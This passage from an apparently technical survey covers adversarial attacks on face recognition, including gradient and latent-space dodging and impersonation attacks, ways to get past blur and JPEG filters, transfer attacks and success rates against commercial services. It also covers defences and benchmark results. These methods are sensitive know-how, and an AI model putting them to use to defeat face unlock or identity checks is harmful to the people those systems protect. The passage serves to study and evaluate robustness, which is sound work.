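If a value has moved more than ε from the original, the clip operation moves it back to the limit. Yang and colleagues used 20 steps of size α = 1.5ε/20. With a budget of 8 levels out of 255, each step is 0.6 levels. The steps add up to 12 levels, so a value can reach the limit and still move back if the gradient changes sign.

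Projected gradient descent (PGD) works like BIM but usually starts from a random point within the budget. Yang and colleagues found that the two performed similarly and ran only BIM. The random start matters if a dodger begins with the enrolled picture itself, because D and its gradient are then both 0, so BIM has no direction to follow. Testers can also run several random starts and keep the worst result for each image, as *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) does with three. Under the ℓ2 norm, the attacker steps along the gradient itself and shrinks the whole perturbation whenever its norm exceeds ε.

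The Carlini–Wagner attack is a minimum-norm attack. In the version that Yang and colleagues wrote for dodging, it minimises

‖δ‖² + c · max(τ − D(x + δ, y), 0).

While the face still matches, the second term is positive, and minimizing it pushes the embeddings apart. Once D passes the threshold τ, that term is zero and the attack only reduces the size of the change. A binary search sets c, because the attack never crosses the threshold if c is too low and makes a larger change than necessary if c is too high. For impersonation, the second term becomes max(D − τ, 0).

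The choice of attack affects the measured robustness. Against ArcFace, a widely used face model, the median ℓ2 change needed for dodging was 1.09 levels per value with FGSM, 0.83 with BIM and 0.79 with Carlini–Wagner. The gap can be larger for defended models. In *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026), an image classifier with about 83% ordinary accuracy kept about 60% under PGD but 50% under Carlini–Wagner, so testing with PGD alone would overstate its robust accuracy by about ten points.

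### The RobFR benchmark

Yang and colleagues tested 15 ordinary face models, nine defended ones and two commercial services, from Microsoft and Tencent. Their main data set was Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), whose standard test has 3,000 pairs of photos of the same person and 3,000 pairs of different people. They used three measures:

- the attack success rate, as a share of all attacked pairs;
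- the median minimum perturbation, which they estimated for each pair with a binary search over ε;
- the attack success rate at every budget, which is a robustness curve turned upside down.

The table gives the median minimum perturbation for some of the models, in pixel levels out of 255. The ℓ2 figures are root-mean-square changes per pixel value, so they can be compared between models with different input sizes.

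| Model or defence | Accuracy without attack | Dodging, ℓ∞ (BIM) | Impersonation, ℓ∞ (BIM) | Dodging, ℓ2 (Carlini–Wagner) | Impersonation, ℓ2 (Carlini–Wagner) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 99.2% | 1.17 | 1.31 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| ShuffleNetV1 | 99.5% | 1.28 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| ArcFace | 99.5% | 1.53 | 1.20 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| ResNet50 | 99.7% | 1.59 | 1.05 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| JPEG compression | 99.6% | 2.77 | 2.23 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
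| Random resizing and padding | 99.4% | 4.56 | 4.77 | 1.86 | 2.02 |
| Adversarial training (PGD) | 91.3% | 10.34 | 10.23 | 2.06 | 2.14 |
| Adversarial training (TRADES) | 91.0% | 10.59 | 10.30 | 2.38 | 2.51 |

Across all 15 ordinary models, the ℓ∞ medians under BIM ranged from 1.06 to 1.78 levels for dodging and from 0.77 to 1.41 for impersonation. The customary budget of 8/255 is more than four times the highest of these medians. Nearly every attack would probably have succeeded on every ordinary model at that budget, so testing at it alone could not have shown which models were harder to attack. *StyleAT* (2026) reports that success also rises with budget for attacks that edit a face's appearance rather than directly changing pixel values.

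High accuracy did not make models robust. Yang and colleagues conclude that architecture matters more than the loss function used in training, and that larger models usually resist attacks better. Their figures only loosely support the claim about size. SphereFace, with 28 million parameters, had the lowest dodging median, at 1.06 levels, while MobileFace, with 1.2 million, reached 1.44.

Yang and colleagues also computed perturbations on each model, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8 levels, and tested them on the others. These transfer attacks worked well between models with similar architectures or training losses, and poorly between FaceNet and the rest. The models rely on different parts of the face, so a perturbation tuned to the region one model relies on most may miss the region most important to another. To counter this, they blanked out four small squares around randomly chosen facial landmarks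 at every step, which forced the attack to use the whole face.

With that method, dodging succeeded against Microsoft's service in 76.7% of cases and impersonation in 65.0%. Tencent's service resisted the attacks better, but not reliably. Yang and colleagues set the thresholds for both services themselves, to maximise accuracy on LFW, so a customer with a stricter threshold would have seen different rates. The results apply to the services as they were in 2020.

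### Why impersonation took less change than dodging

With full access to the model, attackers needed a smaller median change for impersonation than for dodging on 14 of the 15 ordinary models, all except FaceNet. Yang and colleagues nevertheless call impersonation harder.

The decision threshold probably explains much of why dodging needs a larger perturbation than impersonation. For each model, Yang and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best accuracy on LFW, where half of the pairs are strangers. For ResNet50 this was a distance of 1.618. In a model that separates people well, the embeddings of two strangers are roughly at right angles, so an impersonator starts at a distance of about 2 and has to reduce it by 0.38. If two photos of the same person are 0.7 apart, a dodger has to increase the distance by 0.92, more than twice as much. The measured median perturbations for ResNet50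 differ in the same direction but by a smaller ratio, at 1.05 levels for impersonation and 1.59 for dodging.

Such a threshold is far too lax for a phone. At 99.7% accuracy, ResNet50 gets 18 of the 6,000 pairs in LFW's standard test wrong. If half of those errors are false acceptances, the model accepts 9 of the 3,000 pairs of strangers, or 0.3%, which is 150 times Android's limit of 0.002% (1 in 50,000). The test has too few pairs of strangers to measure a rate that low.

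A stricter threshold could reverse the order. With the threshold at a distance of 1.2, the impersonator in the example has to cover 0.8 and the dodger 0.5. The benchmark's impersonation medians therefore probably understate the change an attacker would need at a phone's threshold, and its dodging medians probably overstate it.

The threshold does not fully explain how large a perturbation an attack needs. Attacks on the model with the lowest threshold, 1.083, still needed only 0.92 levels for impersonation and 1.41 for dodging. Models spread their embeddings differently, so the same distance threshold can be strict for one model and lax for another. A developer has to measure both attacks on the model being deployed, at the threshold it will use.

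The view that impersonation is harder fits transfer attacks better, as the results on Microsoft's service suggest. In these attacks, an impersonator has to match one particular person's embedding without access to the model's gradients.

### Stricter thresholds in two recent studies

Rodriguez Chivata, Ghiani and colleagues measured dodging at two stated false acceptance rates in *A Valid Watermark Is Not a Valid Identity* (October 2026). They studied identity photos that carry an invisible watermark from the issuing authority. The attacker has full access to the face model but none to the watermarking system, and wants the photo to stop matching its holder while the watermark stays readable.

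The attacks used PGD under the ℓ2 norm on 256 by 256 images, with pixel values from 0 to 1, and could change only the face. The table shows the attack success rate on 158 pairs from the Chicago Face Database, with a watermark called StegaFormer. This rate is the share of all 158 pairs that the model accepted before the attack and rejected afterwards.

| ℓ2 budget | ArcFace, false acceptance 1% | ArcFace, false acceptance 0.1% | FaceNet, false acceptance 1% | FaceNet, false acceptance 0.1% |
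|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 0.6% | 2.5% |
| 1.0 | 1.9% | 15.8% | 31.0% | 69.6% |
| 2.0 | 95.6% | 96.2% | 99.4% | 100% |
| 3.0 | 96.2% | 99.4% | 100% | 100% |

Success rises very steeply with the budget. Against ArcFace at the laxer threshold, the attack almost never works at a budget of 1.0 but almost always works at 2.0. At a budget of 2.0 and a false acceptance rate of 0.1%, dodging succeeded more than 96% of the time with every combination of data set, watermark and face model. Spread over the whole picture, that budget is about 1.15 levels per value, similar in size to the changes in the 2020 benchmark. But the study used the same two families of face model, so it does not show whether newer ones do better.

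The stricter threshold made dodging easier, especially at a budget of 1.0, where the success rate against FaceNet rose from 31.0% to 69.6%.

The watermarks mostly survived the attacks. FaceSigns kept more than 99.5% of its hidden bits under plain PGD, while StegaFormer fell to 89.5% against ArcFace at a budget of 2.0 on the Chicago photos. Rodriguez Chivata and colleagues then added penalties for large changes and for fine-grained ones, which raised StegaFormer's figure to 94.5% without lowering the attack success rate at the stricter threshold. A checker who read only the watermark could not tell that the photo no longer matched its holder.

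The modified attack also shows that ArcFace is less robust than the table above suggests. It took 180 steps instead of 80, and each step was more than twice as large relative to the budget. Even with the added penalties, it raised the success rate from 15.8% to 44.3% at a budget of 1.0 and the stricter threshold, so the plain attack had evidently not found the best perturbations within that budget.

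A stricter threshold makes an attack harder when the attacker needs a match. Rosberg, Englund and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks and Identity Leakage in De-Identification Systems*, tested this with a system that replaces faces in video with synthetic ones to protect privacy. The system uses the original face's embedding to choose a different identity. If a perturbation makes the system misread that embedding, the synthetic face may still resemble the real person.

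Their tables show how often a face model still matches the synthetic face to the original person. The effect of the threshold also applies to face unlock, but the percentages do not, because the tests did not involve a stranger trying to unlock a phone. When the attacker had the system's own ArcFace encoder and used PGD under ℓ∞, ArcFace matched 84.6% of the faces at a false acceptance rate of 1 in 1,000, 75.7% at 1 in 10,000, and 42.5% at 1 in 100,000. When FaceNet did the matching, the shares at the same three rates were 38.6%, 2.0%, and 0.1%.

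Averages over six face models and all ten attacks were much lower, at 20.1%, 14.7% and 7.3%. These averages include weak attacks such as artificial fog and snow, but a real attacker would choose a strong one. Android's limit of 1 in 50,000 lies between the two strictest settings, so a test at 1 in 1,000 would overstate how often such attacks succeed at a phone's threshold.

### Adversarial training

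Adversarial training solves a min-max problem:

minimise over the weights w: the average over training images of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of loss(x + δ, label; w) ].

The inner maximisation searches for the perturbation that most increases the current model's loss, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. The two alternate until the weights converge. The ordinary classification loss works here because, during training, a face model classifies images, with one class for each person in the training set. Yang and colleagues limited perturbations to 8/255 and used nine attack steps of 1/255 each, so each weight update takes roughly ten times as much computation as usual.

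In their benchmark, the six adversarially trained models had median ℓ∞ changes of about 10 levels for dodging and 10 to 13 for impersonation, around seven times those of ordinary models. The dodging medians were only slightly above the 8 levels used in training. None of the models had been trained against ℓ2 attacks, and their median ℓ2 change for dodging was less than three times that of ordinary models. Kilany and Mahfouz likewise warn that adversarial training can protect a model against specific attacks but leave it open to others.

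Without any attack, the six models were much less accurate than ordinary ones. The worst scored 85.0% on LFW and the best 91.3%, which means it got 522 of the 6,000 pairs wrong, compared with 18 for the best ordinary models. These figures come from the lax thresholds described above. At a stricter threshold, the adversarially trained models that Kim and colleagues tested rejected far more genuine pairs.

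TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, minimises the ordinary loss on clean images plus a penalty for any difference between the model's outputs on the clean and attacked versions (*SORA*, 2026). The weight on the penalty controls the trade-off between robustness and accuracy, with a larger weight favouring robustness. In the face benchmark, TRADES did slightly better than standard adversarial training against most attacks, at 91.0% accuracy.

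Recent work on other image tasks has reduced the accuracy that models lose on clean images when trained to resist attacks. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) trains models on a mixture of clean images and images perturbed within several size limits. One of its CIFAR-10 models had 92.1% accuracy without an attack, 66.7% at a limit of 4/255 and 43.5% at 8/255. Using clean images more often in training raised accuracy on them but did not consistently improve robustness at larger limits.

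Place recognition is closer to face verification because it also matches pictures, in this case to find where someone took a photo. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) reports a method that reached a robust score of 47.3% on one model while losing 4.6 points of ordinary accuracy. Plain adversarial training eventually reached 56.1%, but it lost roughly three times as much ordinary accuracy as the paper's method. It had already lost 9.5 points after three passes through the data. It is not known whether the method would work as well for faces.

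Rosberg and colleagues fine-tuned ArcFace on attacked images to reproduce the original model's embeddings. This reduced the average share of matches at a false acceptance rate of 1 in 1,000 from 20.1% to 10.7%. At a false acceptance rate of 1 in 100,000, false rejections on their video data rose from 10.9% to 16.6%, though they call the effect on ordinary performance negligible. The same increase on a phone would mean about one more failed attempt in every eighteen for its owner.

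### Input filters and the 2025 challenge

A defence that takes less computation leaves the model unchanged and cleans up the image first. *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition at the 2025 International Joint Conference on Biometrics in which this approach won one track. In the resilience track, teams built face recognition systems to withstand attacks, and in the detection track they built detectors to tell attacked images from clean ones. The organisers computed the gradient attacks on a public ArcFace model rather than on the teams' own systems, so the contest tested transfer attacks, not attacks with full access.

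The teams trained on ten types of attack and faced four in the final test. Two were gradient attacks, SI-FGSM and PI-FGSM. The other two didn't use gradients. One drew a grid of black lines over the face, and the other altered the most significant bits of the pixel values. The organisers built the test from 11,000 genuine pairs and 100,000 pairs of different people.

The winner of the resilience track, Team-Roma, blurred each image before passing it to a FaceNet model. Against this defense, SI-FGSM succeeded in only 6.1% of impersonation attempts and 14.0% of dodging attempts, and PI-FGSM in 19.8% and 40.6%. The blur did little against the cruder attacks, since the black grid prevented recognition in 71.1% of cases and the altered bits in 81.8%. Another team used a neural network to restore the image before recognition. Dodging with PI-FGSM succeeded less often against this defense, in 27.6%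 of attempts, but the altered bits prevented recognition almost every time.

The only team that used adversarial training came last. Its equal error rate, at which false acceptances and false rejections are equally common, was 39.2% without any attack, compared with 4.1% for Team-Roma. A model that weak on clean images is little evidence about adversarial training in general, though it shows that the method is easy to get wrong.

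In the detection track, the winning network missed 0.19% of attacked images and wrongly flagged 3.5% of clean ones. Team-Roma's detector wrongly flagged only 0.43% of clean images but missed 8.7% of attacked ones, largely because of the black grid. On a phone, each false alarm would add to the owner's failed unlock attempts.

The contest did not include perturbations designed to get past the teams' filters. An attacker who knows about a filter can treat it as the first layer of the model and compute the gradient through both. This is especially easy with blur, because each output pixel is just a weighted average of nearby input pixels. The attack then finds smoother patterns that survive blurring, though these may need to be larger.

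JPEG compression is harder for an attacker to handle because it rounds numbers. A tiny change in a pixel usually leaves the rounded result the same, so the exact gradient is zero almost everywhere. An attacker can run the real compression when computing the output and substitute a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. With random resizing and padding, a perturbation may work for one random choice and fail for the next, so the attacker can average the gradient over many random choices.

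In the RobFR tests, JPEG compression appeared strong against BIM but weak against Carlini–Wagner. The median ℓ2 change for dodging was 1.36 levels under BIM, well above 0.91, the highest figure for any model without a defence. Under Carlini–Wagner it was 0.75, within the range for undefended models. The reason for the gap is uncertain because Yang and colleagues do not explain how their attacks computed gradients through the compression, but the BIM result clearly overstated the protection.

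Random resizing and padding held up better in the same tests. The Carlini–Wagner attack needed a change of 1.86 levels to defeat it, close to the 2.06 needed against PGD adversarial training, and accuracy stayed at 99.4%. That would be an excellent trade-off if the defense also held up against an attacker who averages over the random choices, but Yang and colleagues do not report testing this.

After fine-tuning ArcFace, Rosberg and colleagues also added a blur, and matches at a false acceptance rate of 1 in 100,000 dropped almost to zero. They computed those attacks without accounting for the blur and left attacks that adapt to it for future work. Tremoço and colleagues, citing earlier research, warn that filters and adversarial training often fail against attackers who adapt.

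## Edits to age, pose and expression, and what human judges accept

An attacker who controls an image file can visibly change a face, for example by making it look a little older, turning the head or softening the smile. The result may still pass for an ordinary photo. Researchers call these semantic attacks because they alter what the picture shows.

### Why pixel norms fail for visible edits

When a head turns slightly, every edge in the picture moves, and the pixels along those edges change a great deal. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) gives two examples from other researchers, who rotated and shifted 32 by 32 pictures of a dog and a horse until a classifier got them wrong. The animals looked much the same as before, but each change had an ℓ2 norm of at least 15.83, more than thirty times the usual CIFAR-10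 budget of 0.5, and an ℓ∞ norm of at least 0.87.

Raising the ℓ∞ pixel budget to 0.87 would allow the rotation, but it would also let an attacker paste in almost anyone else's face. Measured by pixel differences, a photo of a woman can be closer to a photo of her neighbour in the same light and pose than to another photo of herself.

A small norm does not guarantee that two images look similar to people either. When Sharif and colleagues changed about 4% of the pixels in handwritten digits, people named the digit correctly only 3% of the time. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) compared several measures with the smallest differences people could notice, and found that neither pixel norms nor SSIM matched human judgement. SSIM is a simpler relative of the MS-SSIM score used in some moderation audits.

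### Distance in a generator's latent space

An image generator turns a list of numbers, called a latent code, into a picture. Similar codes usually produce similar faces, and moving the code in a particular direction may age the face or turn the head. An attacker can therefore limit how far the code moves instead of how much the pixels change.

*StyleAT* introduces an attack of this kind called BoundStyle, which uses the face generator StyleGAN3. It first finds a code l that reproduces the original photo almost exactly, and adjusts the generator so that edits preserve the person's identity better. It then solves

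minimise sim(F(C(G(l + δ))), F(C(xₑ))) subject to ‖δ‖₂ ≤ β.

Here G is the generator, C crops and aligns the face, F computes the embedding, xₑ is the enrolled photo and sim is the similarity of the two embeddings. The attack is essentially PGD with up to 30 steps, applied to the code instead of the pixels. The researchers found that the main directions of the resulting edits corresponded to ageing, lighting and nose shape, a younger look, head pose, and face width.

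The second attack, *DiffPrivate* (Le and Carlsson, 2025), was designed as a privacy tool to let people post photos that friends would recognise but face recognition systems would not. The version relevant here uses Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures by removing noise from a compressed code step by step. The attack finds noisy codes for the photo and tunes the generator's empty text prompt until the generator can reproduce the face. It then changes the code to move the face's embedding away from the original, while a mask confines the edit to important parts of the face and a penalty preserves the picture's structure.

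The original DiffPrivate sets no fixed limit on perturbation size. It stops when a second face model also fails to recognise the picture, or after 250 steps. To produce a robustness curve, *StyleAT* instead caps the ℓ2 norm of the change to the code, ‖Δz‖, at values from 1 to 6.

Latent budgets have no common unit, so a β of 3 in StyleGAN3 cannot be compared with a ‖Δz‖ of 6 in Stable Diffusion. The same β may also alter one person's face more than another's. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks with latent budgets as "unrestricted" because these budgets keep a picture realistic without keeping its pixels close to the original. Human judges have to decide whether the picture still shows the same person.

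### Models and people at the same budgets

*StyleAT* tested seven face models on 372 pairs of photos, 216 from the LFW collection and 156 from the VGG-Face collection. Both photos in a pair showed the same person. The attacker had full access to the model and edited one photo in each pair to make the match fail. Robust accuracy is the share of pairs that the model still matched.

The researchers also asked 181 volunteers whether pairs of photos showed the same person. Each volunteer saw 30 pairs, ten of them showing different people. The other twenty each paired an unaltered photo with either another unaltered photo or an edited one. The table shows the human figures beside the average of the seven models' published results for each data set.

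| Attack and budget | Models, LFW | Models, VGG-Face | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.2% | 99.0% | about 85% |
| BoundStyle, β = 1 | 93.1% | 81.3% | 64.8% |
| BoundStyle, β = 1.5 | 86.0% | 72.6% | 57.3% |
| BoundStyle, β = 2 | 74.1% | 59.7% | 48.2% |
| BoundStyle, β = 3 | 45.8% | 37.1% | 33.2% |
| DiffPrivate, ‖Δz‖ = 1 | 99.0% | 74.2% | – |
| DiffPrivate, ‖Δz‖ = 2 | 98.5% | 66.5% | 69.8% |
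| DiffPrivate, ‖Δz‖ = 3 | 94.6% | 51.3% | 67.2% |
| DiffPrivate, ‖Δz‖ = 4 | 73.5% | 31.8% | 54.9% |
| DiffPrivate, ‖Δz‖ = 5 | 43.7% | 21.7% | 54.5% |
| DiffPrivate, ‖Δz‖ = 6 | 35.4% | 16.3% | 47.0% |

BoundStyle fooled the models, but the average model still did better than people at every budget on both data sets. Only RepVGG fell below the human figure, with 32.0% on VGG-Face at β = 3.

DiffPrivate gives a different result. On LFW, the average model did better than people up to a budget of 4 and worse at 5 and 6. On VGG-Face, it was slightly behind people at 2 and far behind from 3 up. At a budget of 5, people still matched more than half of the edited faces, while the models matched 22% on VGG-Face.

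The likely reason is that DiffPrivate also adds faint noise, which fools models but doesn't bother people. For ResNet, one of the seven models, simple filters such as JPEG compression raised robust accuracy by up to 31.5 percentage points against DiffPrivate, but by at most 6.0 against BoundStyle. DiffPrivate's changes also contained more fine detail. DiffPrivate may therefore fool models more than people partly because it exploits the same weakness as ordinary pixel attacks.

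Human accuracy can also be used to compare attacks whose budgets have different units. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) made a similar comparison by plotting attack success against how often people answered correctly in a perception study. In the table, human accuracy is about the same under BoundStyle at β = 2 (48.2%) and DiffPrivate at a budget of 6 (47.0%), but the models kept 74.1% of the LFW pairs under BoundStyle and only 35.4% under DiffPrivate. With full access and enough time, DiffPrivate is therefore the stronger attack for a given loss of human recognition. BoundStyle is faster, taking 8 seconds per image instead of 79, and its edits transfer better between models.

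At β = 3, two thirds of the answers were "different", compared with about half expected from guessing, so the edit arguably changed the person's identity. At β = 2 and at DiffPrivate's budget of 6, slightly more than half of the answers were "different", but the 95% confidence intervals include 50%. Even the smallest BoundStyle budget lowered people's scores by about 20 points compared with unaltered pairs. If an acceptable edit must leave human judgement almost unchanged, every BoundStyle budget in the study was too large.

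The comparison is only approximate, because volunteers saw random pairs from the two data sets combined, whereas the models were tested on all the selected pairs in each set. The averages could also hide pictures that people match easily and a model does not. Finding them would require testing people and models on the same pairs.

Some of the accuracy loss may come from the generators rather than the attacks. Generators never reproduce a photo perfectly from a latent code, and the models' accuracy without an attack appears to have been measured on the original photos, since it is identical for both generators. Testing unedited reconstructions would separate the two effects, and would be especially useful on VGG-Face, where DiffPrivate's smallest budget already reduced average accuracy from 99.0% to 74.2%.

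The results also depend on the models' decision threshold, which the study set so that 1% of strangers in LFW would match. That is 500 times Android's limit, so at a phone's stricter setting these models would probably reject more pairs of photos of the same person. The tests were dodging attacks on digital files, so they are most relevant to systems that accept uploaded photos, such as online identity checks. The study did not test edits reproduced in front of a camera with make-up or a change of pose.

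### What the StyleAT defence gains

*StyleAT* defends against BoundStyle edits with adversarial training. Running the full attack at every training step would take too long, so it uses three attack steps instead of thirty, at β = 3. The model learns to rate two photos of the same person as more alike, by a set margin, than a photo of that person and the most similar photo of someone else in the batch. It trains this way on clean photos, edited photos, and edited photos with added pixel noise of up to 24/255. Training one model took about four days on eight GPUs, after roughly nine GPU-days of preparation.

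The team applied the defence to two of the seven models. The table shows robust accuracy against an attacker with full access to the defended model, before and after training.

| Attack and budget | ResNet, LFW | RepVGG, LFW | ResNet, VGG-Face | RepVGG, VGG-Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoundStyle, 1 | 93.5 → 97.7% | 92.6 → 97.2% | 84.0 → 88.5% | 80.8 → 89.1% |
| BoundStyle, 2 | 70.8 → 84.3% | 69.4 → 84.7% | 59.6 → 65.4% | 60.3 → 69.9% |
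| BoundStyle, 3 | 39.5 → 50.7% | 40.5 → 54.3% | 34.6 → 35.3% | 32.0 → 35.7% |
| DiffPrivate, 4 | 71.8 → 86.6% | 72.7 → 92.6% | 30.3 → 41.9% | 32.3 → 43.2% |
| DiffPrivate, 5 | 41.7 → 54.2% | 43.5 → 64.4% | 22.6 → 27.7% | 22.6 → 31.0% |
| DiffPrivate, 6 | 33.8 → 47.2% | 38.0 → 50.0% | 17.4 → 18.1% | 17.4 → 20.6% |

Accuracy on clean photos hardly changed. It rose from 99.1% to 99.5% for both models on LFW, and the only loss was 0.6 points for RepVGG on VGG-Face. The adversarially trained models in the 2020 face benchmark lost far more, falling to about 91% or lower, although they had to resist a different kind of attack.

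The defence also helps against DiffPrivate, which the training did not include. On LFW, it brought both models to about the human level or above at budgets of 5 and 6. On VGG-Face, both models remained far below the human level, and some gains were tiny, such as ResNet's improvement of one pair out of 156 at β = 3. The confidence intervals with and without the defence overlap at every budget on that dataset.

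The defence's gains look much larger when the attacker ignores the defence. For RepVGG on LFW, the researchers computed DiffPrivate edits at a budget of 6 on the original model and tested them on the defended one. Robust accuracy rose from 38.0% to 88.9%, while the best simple filter reached 69.9%. When the attacker computed the edits on the defended model instead, robust accuracy was only 50.0%.

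Other defences worked against one attack but not the other. DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model to clean the picture before recognition, raised ResNet's accuracy against DiffPrivate by up to 36.6 points but lowered it against BoundStyle by up to 6.0 points. Training on adversarial patches also helped against DiffPrivate but mostly made BoundStyle more effective.

All these attacks aimed at dodging, so the results don't show whether the defended models are easier to impersonate. This matters because the training labels faces edited at β = 3 as the same person, when most people would say they show someone else. Sharif and colleagues warned in 2018 that adversarial training can teach a model to classify images differently from humans if its perturbation budget allows changes that humans would not accept.

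### Where a robustness curve should end

The same difficulty arises with ordinary pixel budgets. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a CIFAR-10 model that kept 74% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. They then showed people some of the pictures that had fooled it, and estimated human accuracy on the attacked data at about 90%. In the remaining tenth, the attack had changed the picture so much that the original label no longer fitted. A model that always agreed with people would therefore score about 90%, so this model has about 16 points left to gain, not 26. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) similarly argues that some changes in a model's decision within 8/255 should not count as failures, because the perturbation also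 changes what people see in the image.

A limit based on human judgment can require that nobody notices the edit, or that people still recognise the person. The first is usually stricter. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), volunteers viewing face photos picked out the altered picture 35% of the time at 4/255, which the paper treats as chance level, and 61% of the time at 8/255. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), which tested 330 people, used 8/255 as its example of a "highly perturbed" image. A careful viewer may notice noise at 8/255 even though the face still looks like the same person.

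Fazlija and colleagues count an attack that makes visible edits as successful only if the model mislabels the altered picture, people still give it the same label as the original, and their average rating of how modified it looks stays within a set tolerance of the rating for real pictures. They tested six attacks on ordinary photographs with 346 participants, and all six produced pictures that looked noticeably altered. *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026) asked people to score visible artefacts in faces from 1 to 5 after a two-second look, and found its lighting-based changes less noticeable than those of two earlier attacks. That is a reasonable test for a picture on social media, but it does not establish whether viewers would still recognise the person.

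The right limit on edits depends on who would otherwise make the decision. *Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that friends looking at a shared photo rely on context and a general impression rather than careful analysis of the face. They may accept edits that a stranger comparing two photos would reject. An official checking a licence application is more like that stranger.

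The point where people fail may be too low a limit for models, which already beat the volunteers on unaltered pairs, 99% to about 85%. A face that people no longer recognise may still contain enough information for a match. If somebody edits their photo to obtain a second licence, the authority wants the system to catch it even when its staff cannot. But a heavily edited face may resemble a real stranger, and a model that accepts such large changes could confuse the two. A developer can test this by measuring false acceptances on edited photos of strangers alongside robust accuracy. Without that measurement, I would not count a match beyond the human limit as an improvement.

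Human judgement is an uncertain measure. In *MYSTIQUE* (2026), a study of transferring one person's facial identity to another picture, agreement between raters was only 0.34 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *AlignFace* (2026) criticises existing similarity measures for assuming that everyone perceives faces the same way, when perceptions vary between groups of people. A budget based on one convenience sample may therefore not suit another population.

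Automatic scores are easier to obtain than human judgements but cannot safely replace them. Le and Carlsson judged DiffPrivate's pictures with LPIPS, a learned measure of visual difference, which cannot show whether viewers would recognise the person. *FED-Bench* (2026) compared automatic identity scores with human judgements of edited facial expressions. Agreement ranged from 0.54 to 0.66, where chance is 0.5, and ArcFace did best among the measures applied to the face region. Using ArcFace to set the budget for an attack on face recognition would also be circular, because a successful attack lowers the score that is supposed to show whether the identity has changed.

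## Attacks on face systems whose inner workings are unknown

An attacker who doesn't know a face model's inner workings can still attempt a transfer attack, computing the perturbation on their own model, called a surrogate. If the target returns scores, the attacker can learn from those too. When the system uses a camera, the perturbation must also work after being made into a physical object and photographed.

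### Why perturbations transfer

In the earlier example, a linear model has 37,632 pixel values and weights of 0.001 or −0.001, and its score is 0.3 above the decision threshold. An attacker who knows the sign of every weight needs to change each pixel value by about 2/255 to reach the threshold. An attacker who has only a surrogate model, whose weights agree in sign with the target's for 60% of the pixel values, needs about 10/255. This is because 60% of the changes move the target's score toward the threshold and 40% move it away, which leaves a fifth of the full effect. At 50% agreement, the attack would do no better than random noise. A transfer attack can therefore work when the two models agree only modestly, but it needs a larger perturbation.

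Models trained for the same task tend to agree because they learn many of the same features. Kim and colleagues found more specific evidence for face models. They took two models, each with a generator that turns embeddings back into pictures, and gave both the same list of scores for how similar a face should be to each of a set of reference images. Each model produced a face that fitted the scores, and the researchers used a third model to check whether the two faces showed the same person. Almost all of 10,000 random score lists gave a match when the reference images were faces made for the purpose, more than half did when they were random photos of faces, and hardly any did when they were random pixels. The models evidently arrange faces in similar relative positions, even though the numbers in their embeddings differ.

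*Towards Transferable Adversarial Attack against Deep Face Recognition* (2020) points out that face models can differ in training data, loss function and architecture. A perturbation tuned too closely to one surrogate model exploits that model's peculiarities and may have little effect on others. Attackers therefore compute the perturbation on several models at once, or average the gradient over successive steps to keep its direction steadier. The paper's method randomly switches off parts of the surrogate during the attack, for a similar purpose to the blanked-out facial landmarks in RobFR.

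Adversarially trained models can make unusually good surrogates. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) computed perturbations on a variety of ImageNet models, changing each pixel by up to 16 levels, twice the usual limit. Perturbations computed on adversarially trained models transferred better than those computed on ordinary models, especially to other adversarially trained models. If this also holds for faces, a company that publishes a robust face model helps attackers fool its competitors' robust models.

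### Architecture against training data

In *FACESEC* (2021), Tong, Chen and colleagues measured which facts about a face system help an attacker most. They built five systems that each recognise 100 people and attacked them with four kinds of dodging perturbation. One was noise over the whole image with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The other three allowed changes of any strength, but only within a glasses frame, on stickers covering about 20% of the image, or in a coarse grid of colours on a face mask. The team added these items digitally. The table shows the published attack success rates, averaged over the five systems. Each rate is the share of 100 test photos, one per person, that the system got wrong.

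| What the attacker knows | Noise | Glasses | Stickers | Face mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither training data nor architecture | 76% | 11% | 2% | 28% |
| Training data only | 79% | 13% | 3% | 36% |
| Architecture only | 91% | 55% | 40% | 68% |
| Both | 98% | 99% | 97% | 100% |

Knowing the training data raised the attack's success rate by at most 8 percentage points, while knowing the architecture raised it by 16 to 44. The one exception among the twenty combinations of system and attack was noise against a mid-sized ArcFace model, where knowing the training data helped more.

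The experiment probably exaggerates the difference. The team built every system by adding a final layer to a published model of the same architecture and then training it further. If the attacker's surrogates started from the same published models, as the description suggests, an attacker who knew the architecture also had the target's initial weights. The attacker who lacked the training data still used other photos of the same 100 people. A vendor that trains its own model from scratch would give away less by revealing its architecture.

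These systems also choose among people they were trained on, whereas a phone compares two photos of someone who wasn't in its model's training data. Tong and colleagues tested two models on this comparison task at a false acceptance rate of 0.1%, with an attacker who knew neither fact. Glasses succeeded in 79% and 54% of dodging attempts, compared with 23% and 13% for the same two architectures in the first test. The low figures in the table's top row therefore don't show that face verification resists these attacks.

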